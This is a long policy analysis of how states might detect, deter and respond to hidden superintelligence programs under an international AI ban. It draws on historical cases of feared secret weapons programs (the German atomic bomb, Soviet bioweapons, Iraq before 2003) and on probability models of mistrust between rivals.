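The best-known recent discussion of doing this to China is *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report for the think tank CNAS by Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration. The report concerns a race to AGI with no ban in force, and assumes for the sake of argument that AGI is imminent or already exists. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes its options for a country that has fallen behind. Stokes thinks cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation", and notes that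 "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions".

The report's formal recommendation is milder than that headline. Stokes wants Washington to run an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and has said that agencies should start working out what intelligence would justify an attack. That is sensible, because officials would otherwise have to invent a standard of proof during a crisis. Stokes also weakens the case for attacking by arguing that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, since a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power, and that AGI is not the guiding goal for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley.

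Bombing a hidden program is harder than bombing a commercial data center. The attacker has to know where all of it is, and a state that expects an attack can divide its chips among several sites or put them underground. If a strike knocks out three of four equal sites, a program whose efficiency triples every year needs only about 15 months to make up for the lost computing power.

### Acting on a false alarm

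China has hundreds of nuclear weapons, whereas Iran has none. MAIM's proponents treat missile strikes as a last resort, but Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still count military escalation among the main dangers of relying on sabotage. The danger is greatest when the accused state has not violated the ban.

In the earlier example, a government that saw a 5% chance that its rival was cheating should have raised that estimate to only 46% after an alarm. If it attacked then, it would more likely than not be attacking a state that had kept its word. A second alarm, from an independent and equally reliable source, would raise the estimate to 93%.

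Suppose a real program would succeed half the time if left alone, and its success would be exactly as bad as a nuclear war. Suppose also that a cyberattack stops a real program 40% of the time and has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war, while a missile strike stops it 80% of the time and has a 20% chance of starting one. These numbers are guesses, but they show how much depends on the evidence.

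| Response | Effect on total risk after one alarm | Effect after two independent alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Falls by 7 percentage points | Falls by 17 points |
| Missile strike | Rises by 2 points | Falls by 17 points |

After one alarm, the strike removes 18 percentage points of risk from the rival's program (46% × 50% × 80%) but adds 20 points of risk from war. Even after two alarms, it does no better than the cyberattack. The calculation also leaves out the response of a rival that had no secret program, which would have strong reason to quit the ban and start one after being attacked.

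AI Frontiers presents a frightened government's choice as one between waiting and attacking. A ban with inspections would also let it request an inspection. Other states would lose only a few days by asking, and they would learn something even from a refusal. This is another reason to take away the superpowers' veto over inspections, since a government that can't get an answer by asking is more likely to attack.

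### Resuming development

A state that has kept to the ban could also respond by restarting its own program, with far more chips than the hidden program has. This threat is weaker than the chip advantage suggests, because the cheater has legal chips too and can use its secret algorithms on all of them once the ban collapses.

Suppose other states confirm the violation in month 43 of the timeline and both sides start racing. The cheater's declared data centers hold a tenth of the world's chips, roughly China's share at the end of 2025 according to Epoch AI, and the complying state has the rest. With the algorithms known when the ban began, reaching superintelligence would take a year using all the world's chips. By month 43, the hidden program's algorithms are about 51 times as efficient as those, and from then on the efficiency of each side's algorithms triples every year.

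| Who is racing | Share of the world's chips | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Complying state | 90% | 9 months |
| Cheater, with hidden chips only | 0.25% | 23 months |
| Cheater, with its legal chips as well | About 10% | 2 months |

The complying state wins easily if the cheater has only its hidden chips, but loses badly if the cheater can also use its legal ones. The result depends on how good the secret research was. If the hidden program had improved its algorithms only 1.6-fold a year, the cheater would need about 12 months even with its legal chips, and the complying state would finish first. Neither outcome is safe, because a nine-month race leaves hardly any time to work out how to control the AI it produces.

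Restarting is therefore a poor first response. If the cheater's legal chips stay off, the complying state has time to try every other response first. The MIRI team worries that governments will restart anyway. Governments that have their own hardware and are unsure that anyone can stop the violator may abandon the agreement and join the race.

### Data centers within a rival's reach

Plan A would put each side's legal chips where that side can't defend them. The United States would build its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada, next to the United States. If the deal collapsed, each side would destroy its chips abroad as it left, to keep the other from seizing them. Both would then fall back on smaller stocks in "cold storage" at home, in proportion to what they had before the deal. One of Plan A's authors argues that more distant sites would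 be worse, because one side might be able to defend its chips, or the two might fight a war over them.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, replies that vulnerable data centers could invite the attacks they are meant to prevent. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because submarines survive a first strike, so nobody has to rush to fire. A data center that a rival could seize within hours gives its owner a reason to destroy it at the first alarm, even a false one. Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, although both are sovereign countries with their own interests.

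Wrecking data centers is still far better than exchanging missiles, and if a false alarm led both sides to lose their chips, very few people would die. But the arrangement is much less suited to a hidden program than to a quarrel between two honest parties, because the hidden chips survive. With 200 million legal chips in the world, a hidden program with 500,000 has 0.25% as many. If both sides destroyed 99% of the legal chips, the hidden program would have 25% as many. States that discovered a hidden program would need to deal with its chips before they destroyed their own.

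A critic in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario points out that Plan A explains how companies would answer to national regulators, but has almost nothing on how the two governments would settle a dispute about what those regulators should allow. Neither government has a set way to enforce its view short of destroying the other's chips.

### How an agreement might break down

Most of the ways an agreement could fail involve no hidden program. The AI Futures Project estimates a 50% chance of breakdown or serious decline within ten years (Friedman gives this as 48%). If the risk is constant, that is about 7% a year, or 32% over the 5.5 years that the hidden program in the timeline would need. The Plan A author who put the risk from hidden programs at 20% considers a successful one about 1.3 times as harmful as a breakdown. Using the 50% estimate, breakdown accounts for nearly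 twice as much expected harm as hidden programs.

A government preoccupied with secret cheating may therefore be guarding against a smaller danger than the open breakdown of the deal. An open breakdown is at least visible, so a state that has complied can respond at once. But the two dangers overlap, because a suspected violation is one of the more likely reasons for a deal to break down.

Friedman argues that better monitoring can't fix this, because it can show whether a state has broken the rules but can't give that state a reason to keep accepting them as its leaders and relative power change. He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, along with third-party dispute resolution and withdrawal periods. By contrast, nearly 40% of arms control agreements have no oversight at all, according to Uppsala University (2026), whose researchers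 say that nothing slows the collapse of agreements that lack enforcement.

MIRI's draft agreement includes a withdrawal rule meant to slow a collapse. A state that wants to leave must spend 12 months helping to neutralize its large chip clusters, and other states may still act against it afterwards if it races for superintelligence. A government close to building superintelligence would ignore the rule, but the rule would still help distinguish a government that is only tired of the agreement from one racing to build superintelligence, because only the first has any reason to let inspectors watch it switch off its chips.

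## Past cases in which states feared a rival's secret weapons program

Nobody has ever discovered a hidden superintelligence program, so the historical evidence about such fears comes from other weapons. Three well-known cases are the German atomic bomb that American scientists feared during the Second World War, the Soviet biological weapons program, and the weapons that the United States expected to find in Iraq in 2003.

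### The German atomic bomb

Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in late 1938, which made an atomic bomb conceivable. The physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, who had both left Europe for the United States, were extremely worried about what Germany would do. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, many people thought Germany might be as much as two years ahead. They had little information, so they assumed Germany's best scientists were working on a bomb with the support of all the country's industry.

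In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Fear of a German bomb became the main reason for the Manhattan Project, the secret American effort to build one first. There was some evidence to support this fear. HistoryNet points out that German scientists had started uranium research two years before the Americans. When Allied raids damaged a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a key ingredient for one type of reactor, the Germans quickly rebuilt it.

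General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, sent a team code-named Alsos into Europe behind the advancing armies to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 it reached Strasbourg, where Germany had given several leading physicists university posts. The physicists refused to talk, but the mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found their papers. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit calling these "irrefutable documentary evidence" that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. The Americans learned this only after more than five years and the capture of the city.

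The discovery at Strasbourg came eight months before the first American test. It removed the original reason for the project, but by then there were others. Two months before the discovery, Roosevelt and Winston Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan, and some officials also expected it to give them leverage over the Soviet Union. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project at the end of 1944, once it was clear that Germany would not have a bomb, but nearly all of his colleagues stayed. A government that starts a secret superintelligence program only because it fears a rival should not count on stopping if the fear turns out to be unfounded.

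The Germans made the opposite mistake. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* (2013) reproduces conversations among captured German scientists who had just heard about Hiroshima. They were incredulous, and Werner Heisenberg, Germany's best-known nuclear physicist, suggested that "some dilettante in America" had bluffed the authorities. The Manhattan Project had employed more than 100,000 people, but its size alone did not reveal it to the Germans. Soviet intelligence knew a great deal about the project because Klaus Fuchs and other spies were working inside it.

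### The Soviet biological weapons program

President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would give up biological weapons. American officials had concluded that the weapons had little military use, so the country lost little by renouncing them. By the end of 1972 the government had destroyed its stocks, with American and foreign reporters watching, and was converting its laboratories to other work.

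A few months before Nixon's announcement, Britain had proposed a treaty to ban biological weapons everywhere. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, testimony to the House of Representatives, recounts how American and Soviet negotiators removed a ban on research and a system of on-site verification from the British draft. The resulting Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system. More than 70 countries, including the Soviet Union, signed it in April 1972, and it took effect in 1975. The Communist Party's Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the Soviet program at the end of 1971.

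The fullest history is *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who put the program's staff at 65,000 scientists, engineers and support workers. They drew on interviews with Soviet scientists and managers, Central Committee papers, and declassified American and British files, according to CISSM, a research center at the University of Maryland. The program had 40 to 50 facilities and a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. At least seven or eight of its plants were ready to make thousands of tons of germ weapons within a year of an order. But the Soviet military had no way to deliver them to the continental United States, apart from Alaska.

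The KGB, the Soviet security service, had briefed all the scientists whom Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed, telling them that the United States was still developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. When Soviet officials toured a former American weapons site in August 1972, the health minister complained that the visit was superficial. In *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, Zilinskas (2016) thinks that the heads of Soviet intelligence must nevertheless have known that the American program was over. They may not have told anyone else. Military intelligence often exaggerated American capabilities to the generals, who used the figures to get money for weapons.

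An American deception made the false story more believable. From 1965, the FBI and the US Army fed Moscow misleading information about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent continued to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States had a covert biological program. The National Security Council and the CIA did not learn of this until early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

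Historians disagree about how much harm this did. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history as saying that false belief in an American program may have led to the massive expansion of Soviet work on anthrax. Two years later, Leitenberg told Congress that the deception had not affected the Soviet decision to violate the convention. Both judgments could be right, since the first is only about anthrax. The Central Committee papers never mention the deception, but they date from 1986 to 1992, so the omission is weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. The military archives, which might settle the question, are still closed.

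Zilinskas gives six reasons for the Soviet decision, only some of which involve fear of the Americans. The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons program, though it was doing so badly in the late 1960s that commanders considered closing it. It also had a civilian biotechnology industry that could provide cover. The armed forces liked to copy any new American technology, and they believed that the balance of power favored the United States. The Soviets had a good chance of keeping the program secret. Scientists also lobbied for it, above all the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who had influence with the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev.

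Ovchinnikov wanted money to rebuild Soviet genetics, which decades of state-backed pseudoscience had ruined. Nobody in the Central Committee would pay for new drugs, he is quoted as saying, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists agreed that he had done more than anyone to win support for the program. A rival's supposed program gave a strong argument to people who wanted a program for other reasons. A government that hears the same argument about superintelligence should check whether the people making it would run the program they are arguing for.

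In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The following year, the United States said publicly that it suspected a secret weapons program. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that plausible. Other countries had no right to inspect the site, so nobody abroad could confirm the cause. Independent researchers did not reach the city until 1992.

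The decisive evidence came from one man, Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a major laboratory in the program and defected to Britain in 1989, about 18 years after the Central Committee's decision. (Leitenberg dates the defection to late October and Zilinskas to March.) Whistleblowing was evidently much rarer than the one-in-a-thousand yearly chance per person used earlier to illustrate detection. Even if only 1% of the staff understood what the program was for, and Pasechnik was the first of them to expose it, the yearly chance for each of them was closer to one in 12,000.

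Discovery didn't end the program either. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed the Soviet government as many as 15 times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the program but repeatedly denied it. His successor, Boris Yeltsin, admitted that the program existed in 1992 under American pressure and promised to abolish it, but left the officials who ran it in their jobs. That September, Russia agreed to let American and British visitors into its military laboratories. Its negotiators then stalled until the talks collapsed in 1996, and the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Zilinskas wrote in 2016.

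### Iraq before 2003

Iraq cheated before the 1991 Gulf War by running a secret nuclear program that international inspectors largely missed. After the war, the United Nations (UN) ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and sent inspectors with far greater powers. It also kept up the sanctions it had imposed in 1990, when Iraq invaded Kuwait.

The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched Iraq after the 2003 invasion, concluded in its key findings, which begin with *Regime Strategic Intent*, that Saddam Hussein ended the nuclear program in 1991 and destroyed his undeclared chemical weapons the same year. The biological program continued in secret, and Iraq greatly expanded its main plant, Al Hakam, between 1992 and 1994, while inspectors were in the country. Iraq abandoned the program in late 1995 because discovery would have ruined its chances of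 getting sanctions lifted, and Al Hakam was gone by the end of 1996. The Survey Group found signs of missile work after that, but none of a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons program.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2003) reported in October 1997 that it saw no sign that Iraq could still produce useful amounts of nuclear weapons material. But inspections stopped in December 1998. For the next four years the agency relied on satellite images and other outside information, and could not determine whether Iraq was complying. After its inspectors returned, the IAEA told the Security Council that "no remote analysis can replace on-site inspection."

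In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program and could build a bomb by the end of the decade. They also believed it had biological weapons, mobile laboratories to make more, and perhaps 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. All of this was false. The presidential commission that investigated the failure called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all of their judgments about these weapons (WMD Commission, *Report to the President of the United States*, 2005).

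Fear of being fooled again was one cause. Iraq had deceived the agencies before 1991, so they had good reason to suspect that it was doing so again. But the WMD Commission found that this suspicion became a presumption, and analysts in effect demanded proof that Iraq did not have the weapons. Some dismissed evidence against their view as a sign of successful concealment. When Iraq bought high-strength aluminum tubes, most agencies decided that they were for enriching uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and were made of the same metal as tubes in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996, but analysts called the rocket explanation a cover story.

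Bad sources made matters worse. Almost everything the agencies believed about the mobile laboratories came from one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. Some of the intelligence in the October assessment came from another source who officials already knew was a fabricator.

Inspectors returned to Iraq on 27 November 2002. The United Nations (2003) reports that by early March, its team responsible for chemical and biological weapons and missiles had made more than 550 visits to about 350 sites, all without notice, and had nearly always got in promptly. The IAEA had made another 218 visits to 141 sites. Its director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council on 7 March that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program and no sign that the aluminum tubes were for enriching uranium. Hans Blix, who led the other team, was more guarded. Iraq had recently become more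 helpful, but it had produced little new evidence about its old weapons, and only 10 of the 38 people the inspectors had asked to interview privately had agreed to their terms. Blix thought answering the remaining questions would take months, rather than weeks or years.

The inspectors left ten days later, and the United States and its allies invaded on 20 March. The war killed about 4,500 American troops and well over 100,000 Iraqis.

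Scholars still disagree about how far fear caused the Iraq War. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides them into two schools. One thinks President George W. Bush's administration mainly wanted to protect the country from Iraqi weapons and their possible use by terrorists. The other thinks the administration wanted to preserve and extend American dominance. If the second school is right, more accurate intelligence might not have prevented the invasion, though it would have made the war much harder to justify in public.

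Saddam Hussein also did a poor job of proving his innocence. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) argues that Iraq had no good option, because both new admissions about its past weapons and continued denial made other states less willing to lift the sanctions. According to Charles Duelfer, the Survey Group's head, Saddam also wanted the world to believe that he had more weapons than he did (PBS, 2004). Iraqi officials saw Iran as their main enemy in the region. As the Americans suspected, Saddam hoped to rebuild some of his arsenal once sanctions ended, but he did not have the weapons they thought he had.

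### False alarms and missed programs

Each of these cases involves more than one suspicion. Comparing the programs gives a better idea of how often rivals guessed correctly.

| Program | What rivals believed | What was true | How the truth emerged |
|---|---|---|---|
| German atomic bomb | Perhaps two years ahead | Far behind | Captured papers, after about 5 years |
| American atomic bomb | German scientists doubted it even after Hiroshima | Real | Its use, after about 3 years |
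| American biological weapons after 1969 | Soviet scientists heard that the work continued | Abandoned | Soviet agencies searched for about 20 years and found no program |
| Soviet biological weapons after 1971 | Western suspicion, but no proof | Real | A defector, after about 18 years |
| Iraqi biological weapons, 1991–1995 | Inspectors suspected them | Real | Inspections and a defector, after about 4 years |
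| Iraqi nuclear, biological and chemical weapons in 2002 | Almost certain | Abandoned | A search of the country after the invasion |

The fears that drove the largest decisions, in the first and last rows, were badly wrong. Germany did not detect the Manhattan Project, and for nearly two decades Western governments could not prove that the Soviet Union was violating a treaty. In these cases, a government's level of alarm was weak evidence of whether its rival had a program.

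The American scientists of 1939 and the analysts of 2002 both had little information and assumed the worst until someone proved otherwise. The assumption was easier to defend for the scientists, because Germany was a dangerous enemy, it was known to be studying uranium, and nobody could inspect its laboratories. But by March 2003, inspectors were visiting any Iraqi site they liked, and more evidence was arriving every week.

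Iraq's biological weapons program stayed secret for about four and a half years under inspection, while the Soviet program, which was not inspected, stayed secret for about 18 years and continued after it was exposed. The comparison overstates the value of inspection, because Iraq was a defeated country under crushing sanctions, and the inspectors there had powers that neither the United States nor China would grant. The inspectors were also lucky that Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programs, defected in 1995, after which Iraq admitted much more. But the defection helped partly because inspectors were there to follow it up.

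Inspection was also much better at clearing an innocent state. In about 100 days, the IAEA came closer to the truth about Iraq's nuclear program than American intelligence had in four years. But the United States did not accept the result. No inspection can reassure a government that treats a lack of evidence as a sign that its rival hides things well. Parties to a superintelligence ban could reduce this problem by agreeing before an inspection which findings would settle whether a state is complying.

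### How far the cases apply to AI

Three cases are too few to show how often such fears are right, and famous cases may not be typical. Historians can't study a hidden program that nobody ever found, so the average time to discovery may be longer than these cases suggest. But historians are also more likely to write about wars and scandals than about a correct suspicion that led to a quiet warning and a quiet retreat, which would leave little trace.

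AI programs also differ from these weapons programs in how easily a rival can detect them. A plant that grows anthrax looks much like one that makes vaccines, and the Soviet Union ran much of its bioweapons program through an organization that claimed to be civilian. Large data centers are easier to spot, and states can now look for them with satellites, which did not exist in 1944. Small-scale research on better algorithms, however, is harder to find than any of the weapons programs.

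States that failed to notice a hidden superintelligence program would also have less time to recover from the mistake. The Soviet biological program ran for 18 years before it was exposed without giving Moscow power over anyone, partly because the West still had nuclear weapons. The hidden AI program described earlier, with a breakout time of 5.5 years, would finish in less than a third of that time. Discovering it after 18 years would be too late, and discovering it after five, as with Germany, would leave about six months to respond.

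The other large difference is the danger to the owner. An atomic bomb or a tank of anthrax does not act on its own, and its owner can survive an accident. After the accident at Sverdlovsk killed dozens of its own citizens, the Soviet government closed the plant but continued production in Kazakhstan. This suggests that an early accident with AI might not frighten a government into ending a secret program. It also gives a government reason to doubt that its own secret program would stop in time.

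## Military exemptions and secret reserve programs

A government may doubt that it could control a superintelligence and still fear that its rival is building one. Instead of simply complying with a ban, it could:

1. exempt its armed forces and intelligence agencies openly
2. run a secret program
3. research defenses
4. keep a declared reserve of chips or paused AI models
5. spend more on intelligence
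6. propose a joint program with its rival

Some of these precautions would frighten the rival far more than others.

### Telling defense from offense

The classic account of the security dilemma comes from the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*. Jervis argued that its severity depends mainly on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether a rival can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Together these give four cases:

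| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Preparations look alike** | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm like aggressors | There is a dilemma, but both sides may be able to feel safe |
| **Preparations look different** | Aggression is possible, but its preparations give warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought the top right case fitted most of history and that Europe before 1914 came closest to the top left. European leaders in 1914 hurried to mobilize because they expected the attacker to win, although defense was much stronger than they realized. Similarly, a government that believes superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage will behave as if offense is stronger, even if Fearon is right that nuclear deterrence would survive.

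AI also tends to make offensive and defensive preparations hard to tell apart. Rendall and colleagues note that, unlike planes or missiles, it "escapes easy counting", and that tests of its capabilities are imprecise. Two governments could disagree about how the same laboratory affects the balance of power. A frightened state can do little about whether technology favors offense or defense, but it can choose precautions that its rival will recognize as defensive.

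| Option | What it protects against | How it looks to the rival | Can inspectors check it? | Danger it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open exemption | Falling behind in military AI, exposure of secrets | A superintelligence program with legal cover | Barely | Loss of control, a matching exemption |
| Secret program | A rival's breakout, if the program finishes first | Invisible until found, then cheating | No | Loss of control, sabotage or war |
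| Defensive research | Damage from a rival's AI | Harmless, unless it could also help an attack | Partly | Methods that attackers can use |
| Declared reserve | Responding too slowly to cheating | A visible head start | Chips yes, models poorly | A faster race if the ban fails |
| More intelligence | Surprise | Ordinary spying, or theft | No | Stolen methods, sabotage |
| Joint program | A rival pulling ahead unseen | Reassuring | Yes, from inside | Loss of control, skills that help a cheater |

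### How a precaution becomes a race

Suppose two evenly matched states, A and B, are both obeying a ban, and each is 95% sure the other is too. B then learns that A has an AI program on a military base that inspectors cannot enter. A wants the program only as a precaution, but B doesn't know that. B thinks 90% of cheaters would have such a program, and so would 30% of honest states.

The evidence is therefore three times as likely if A is cheating. B's odds that A is honest fall from 19 to 1 to about 6.3 to 1, or 86%. B opens a similar program to be safe, and A's confidence in B drops to 86% too. Each then expands its program because the other has one. If each expansion also seems three times as likely to come from a cheater, their confidence falls as follows:

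| What each state has seen the other do | Confidence that the other is honest |
|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | 95% |
| Open an exempt program | 86% |
| Expand it once | 68% |
| Expand it twice | 41% |
| Expand it three times | 19% |

In the model by Roussel and colleagues, the required confidence was 79% for a state that thought catastrophe was twice as bad as a safe victory was good, 48% for one that thought it was three times as bad, and 20% for one that thought it was five times as bad. The first state would give up on the ban after one expansion, the second after two and the third after three, although neither A nor B ever meant to build superintelligence.

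The ban could collapse even sooner because each state knows that its rival is becoming suspicious too. If B works out that A's confidence has fallen below A's threshold, B should expect A to start building, even if A has been honest until then. B's confidence could then drop from 68% to almost nothing without any new evidence about A's program.

However, B makes a serious mistake in this example by treating each expansion as fresh evidence of cheating, when A is partly reacting to B. If B realized that 80% of honest but frightened states would expand in A's position, compared with 90% of cheaters, the first expansion would lower its confidence in A's honesty only from 86% to 85%.

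Jervis argued that governments often make this mistake because they assume their rivals know they are peaceful. In 1949, Secretary of State Dean Acheson told senators that any nation calling the NATO treaty a threat should remember that "The guilty flee when no man pursueth." A government that thinks this way about its own exempt laboratory will take its rival's alarm as a sign of guilt. But Jervis also warned against too much sympathy for a rival. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as an insecure statesman with limited grievances, partly because they believed needless fear had helped cause the First World War.

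Inspecting a rival is a better way to stop the spiral of mistrust than guessing at its motives. If an inspection would catch 80% of cheaters and wrongly accuse 5% of honest states, a clean result would raise B's confidence that its rival is honest from 68% to 91%. An exemption that keeps inspectors out would deny B this reassurance.

### What an exemption would cover

A ban that let armed forces build superintelligence could fail without either side cheating. If A announced that it was building one, B would no longer have to guess what A's program was for, and its 5% doubt would become certainty that A was building. B should then build too, unless it thought catastrophe about nine times as bad as a safe victory was good.

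Some Americans have called for a program of this kind. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Katzke and Futerman also cite a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991". They think such arguments clearly give China and Russia reason to worry about their security. If a government had taken this advice, an exemption it wrote would look very threatening, even if it called the exemption defensive.

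A narrower exemption would do less harm, but armed forces may not need one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* lets people keep using current AI, so a military could still use its drones and its tools for analyzing intelligence. The military would lose the right to train much larger models and to research ways to make models more capable.

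A government might propose a compromise in which its military obeys the limit on training runs but can research whatever it likes. As algorithms improved, the military could train more capable models each year within the same limit. If efficiency tripled each year, after three years a training run at the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations would match one of 2.7 × 10²⁵ today. It would be safer to apply the limits on training and research to everyone and exempt certain uses of AI, with inspections that protect military secrets.

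### Why a secret program is worse

Suppose two governments each see a 5% chance that the other has a hidden program, and each starts one just in case. Both still put the chance at 5%, even though each one's rival now has a hidden program.

If each program has a 30% chance of being discovered each year, there is an 88% chance that at least one will be discovered within three years. Discovery would also do more damage than declaring the program would have done. If 5% of honest states and 90% of cheaters would hide such a program, finding one lowers the rival's confidence that the state is honest from 95% to 51%. In the earlier example, a known exemption lowered it only to 86%.

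Jervis observed that weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive. He quoted a nineteenth-century Philadelphia newspaper on knives and sword canes: "Whoever carries such a weapon has prepared himself for homicide." A government might intend to use its secret program only if its rival cheated, but the rival would see only a concealed superintelligence project. Such a project would be an obvious target for the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect.

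A secret reserve program also can't deter cheating, because a rival that doesn't know about it has no reason to change its plans. A hint that the program exists may deter the rival, but it may also persuade the rival to start its own, as the supposed American program persuaded some in Moscow.

### Defenses and better intelligence

Jervis defines a purely defensive weapon as one that can keep an enemy out but can't enter the enemy's territory. Fortifications and warning systems fit this definition. Some research on surviving a rival's AI would also fit, such as work on vaccines, secure software and command systems that hackers can't reach. Such measures would suit the resilience strategy that Frelinger and Mueller recommend.

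A resilient state also needs less confidence in its rival, because being wrong would do it less harm. The state that needed 79% confidence in the spiral above would need only 42% if better defenses meant that losing still left it with 30% of the value of winning, so it would stay in the ban for one more round.

Americans argued about the same question when considering a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. According to Jervis, opponents thought the United States had a large enough safety margin to survive a Soviet lead. Supporters answered, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." A country that can survive more cheating can wait longer for clear evidence before reacting.

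Some defensive research fails Jervis's test, however. A country that depends on missile submarines may study how to hunt submarines to learn what its own might face, but it would need the same knowledge to destroy its rival's. Similarly, a government might study how to build superintelligence with very few chips so its inspectors know what to look for. If the research succeeded, the government would have instructions for the kind of hidden program it was worried about.

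Sharing defensive research can make it less alarming. Jervis recalls that around 1960, some American analysts thought it would be good for both sides if the Soviet Union protected its missiles better, because a less vulnerable rival has less reason to panic. Vaccines and secure software would be good things to share. But good defenses can also make aggression safer. In 1936, Germany's foreign minister predicted that other countries would reconsider their policies once German fortifications kept France out. Similarly, a cheater whose data centers were safe from sabotage would have less to fear from discovery.

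Spending more on intelligence gathering has fewer drawbacks. MIRI's draft supports American and Chinese efforts to gather their own information, since neither country would rely entirely on the other's declarations. With Gan's payoffs and a breakout time of two years, raising the yearly chance of discovery from 20% to 30% lowers the required confidence from 74% to 32%. Spying on a rival's program also doesn't create a second superintelligence that could escape control.

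A state that wants to reassure its rival should monitor it through satellites, informants and financial records rather than by breaking into its computers, because malware used to spy on a laboratory may also be able to steal its work or shut it down. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country hit by secret cyberattacks could enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were compromised.

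### The case for a declared reserve

A reserve makes compliance safer by shortening the time a state needs to respond to cheating. Suppose a hidden program needs two years to reach superintelligence and has a 30% chance of discovery each year.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, gives two figures for how long a restart might take without a reserve: about four months, the fastest construction of a leading AI data center so far, and 12 months, the fastest planned construction of a much larger one that draws a gigawatt. The table adds a ready reserve that takes one month to start, and uses Gan's payoffs.

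| Time needed to restart | Chance of finding the program early enough | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30% | No confidence is enough |
| 4 months | 45% | 44% |
| 1 month | 50% | 34% |

This is a strong argument for a reserve. A state that needed a year to restart without one would do better to cheat even if it trusted its rival completely, but with a reserve it would do better to comply as long as it thought its rival was at least 34% likely to be honest. The benefit almost disappears against a slow program. If breakout takes 5.5 years, cutting the restart time from a year to a month lowers the required confidence only from about 7% to 5%.

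Many proposed bans would also leave states with some usable AI capacity in reserve. Under MIRI's draft, chips in declared data centers can keep running existing models, so a complying state would not have to rebuild everything. An extra reserve would matter most under a ban that dismantled the hardware.

A government also needs a lawful way to use its reserve. Finke recommends a clause letting a state withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, but would leave it out if no country outside the agreement had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. A state that waited out the notice would be in the second row of the table, even if its chips were ready on the first day. Withdrawal clauses can also cause disputes. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and many members still don't recognize its withdrawal.

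### What inspectors could verify

A reserve of chips can be fairly easy to inspect, because inspectors can count the chips, seal the racks and check that no power is going in. The rival would still know that the reserve's owner had a head start, but it would also see any attempt to use the chips. This resembles the case Jervis describes in which attack may be tempting but gives warning.

Paused models are much harder to inspect. Even a trillion-parameter model can fit on a single portable drive, so an inspector who seals one copy can't prove that there isn't another hidden elsewhere.

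The parties could give each other control over their hardware. Finke describes proposals in which each party holds keys to the others' AI infrastructure and can stop development by withholding them. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes a version for Plan A, in which the rival controls kill switches on chips added after the deal. This would be very reassuring, but it would make those chips useless as a reserve against that rival, because a cheater would switch them off. A better lock for a reserve would alert both governments when someone opened it, but neither government could keep it shut.

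### The cost if the ban fails

A reserve that lets an honest state respond quickly also lets both states race quickly. Critics of Plan A call this the "dry tinder" problem, because the chips and methods that accumulate during a deal could make a race much faster if the deal collapsed. Under Plan A, both sides are meant to destroy most of their newer hardware, leaving each with a smaller stock of stored chips.

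Suppose that when the deal begins, all the world's chips together would need a year to reach superintelligence. If research under the deal makes algorithms ten times as efficient, the same chips would need only about five weeks, and the two sides would have to destroy 90% of them to bring the time back to a year. If the stock of chips had also grown tenfold, they would have to destroy 99%.

Knowledge remains even if hardware is destroyed. Under Plan A, companies publish new algorithms, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a defector could start using all the forbidden ones almost immediately. More companies and countries would also have enough chips and know-how to join the race than when the deal began.

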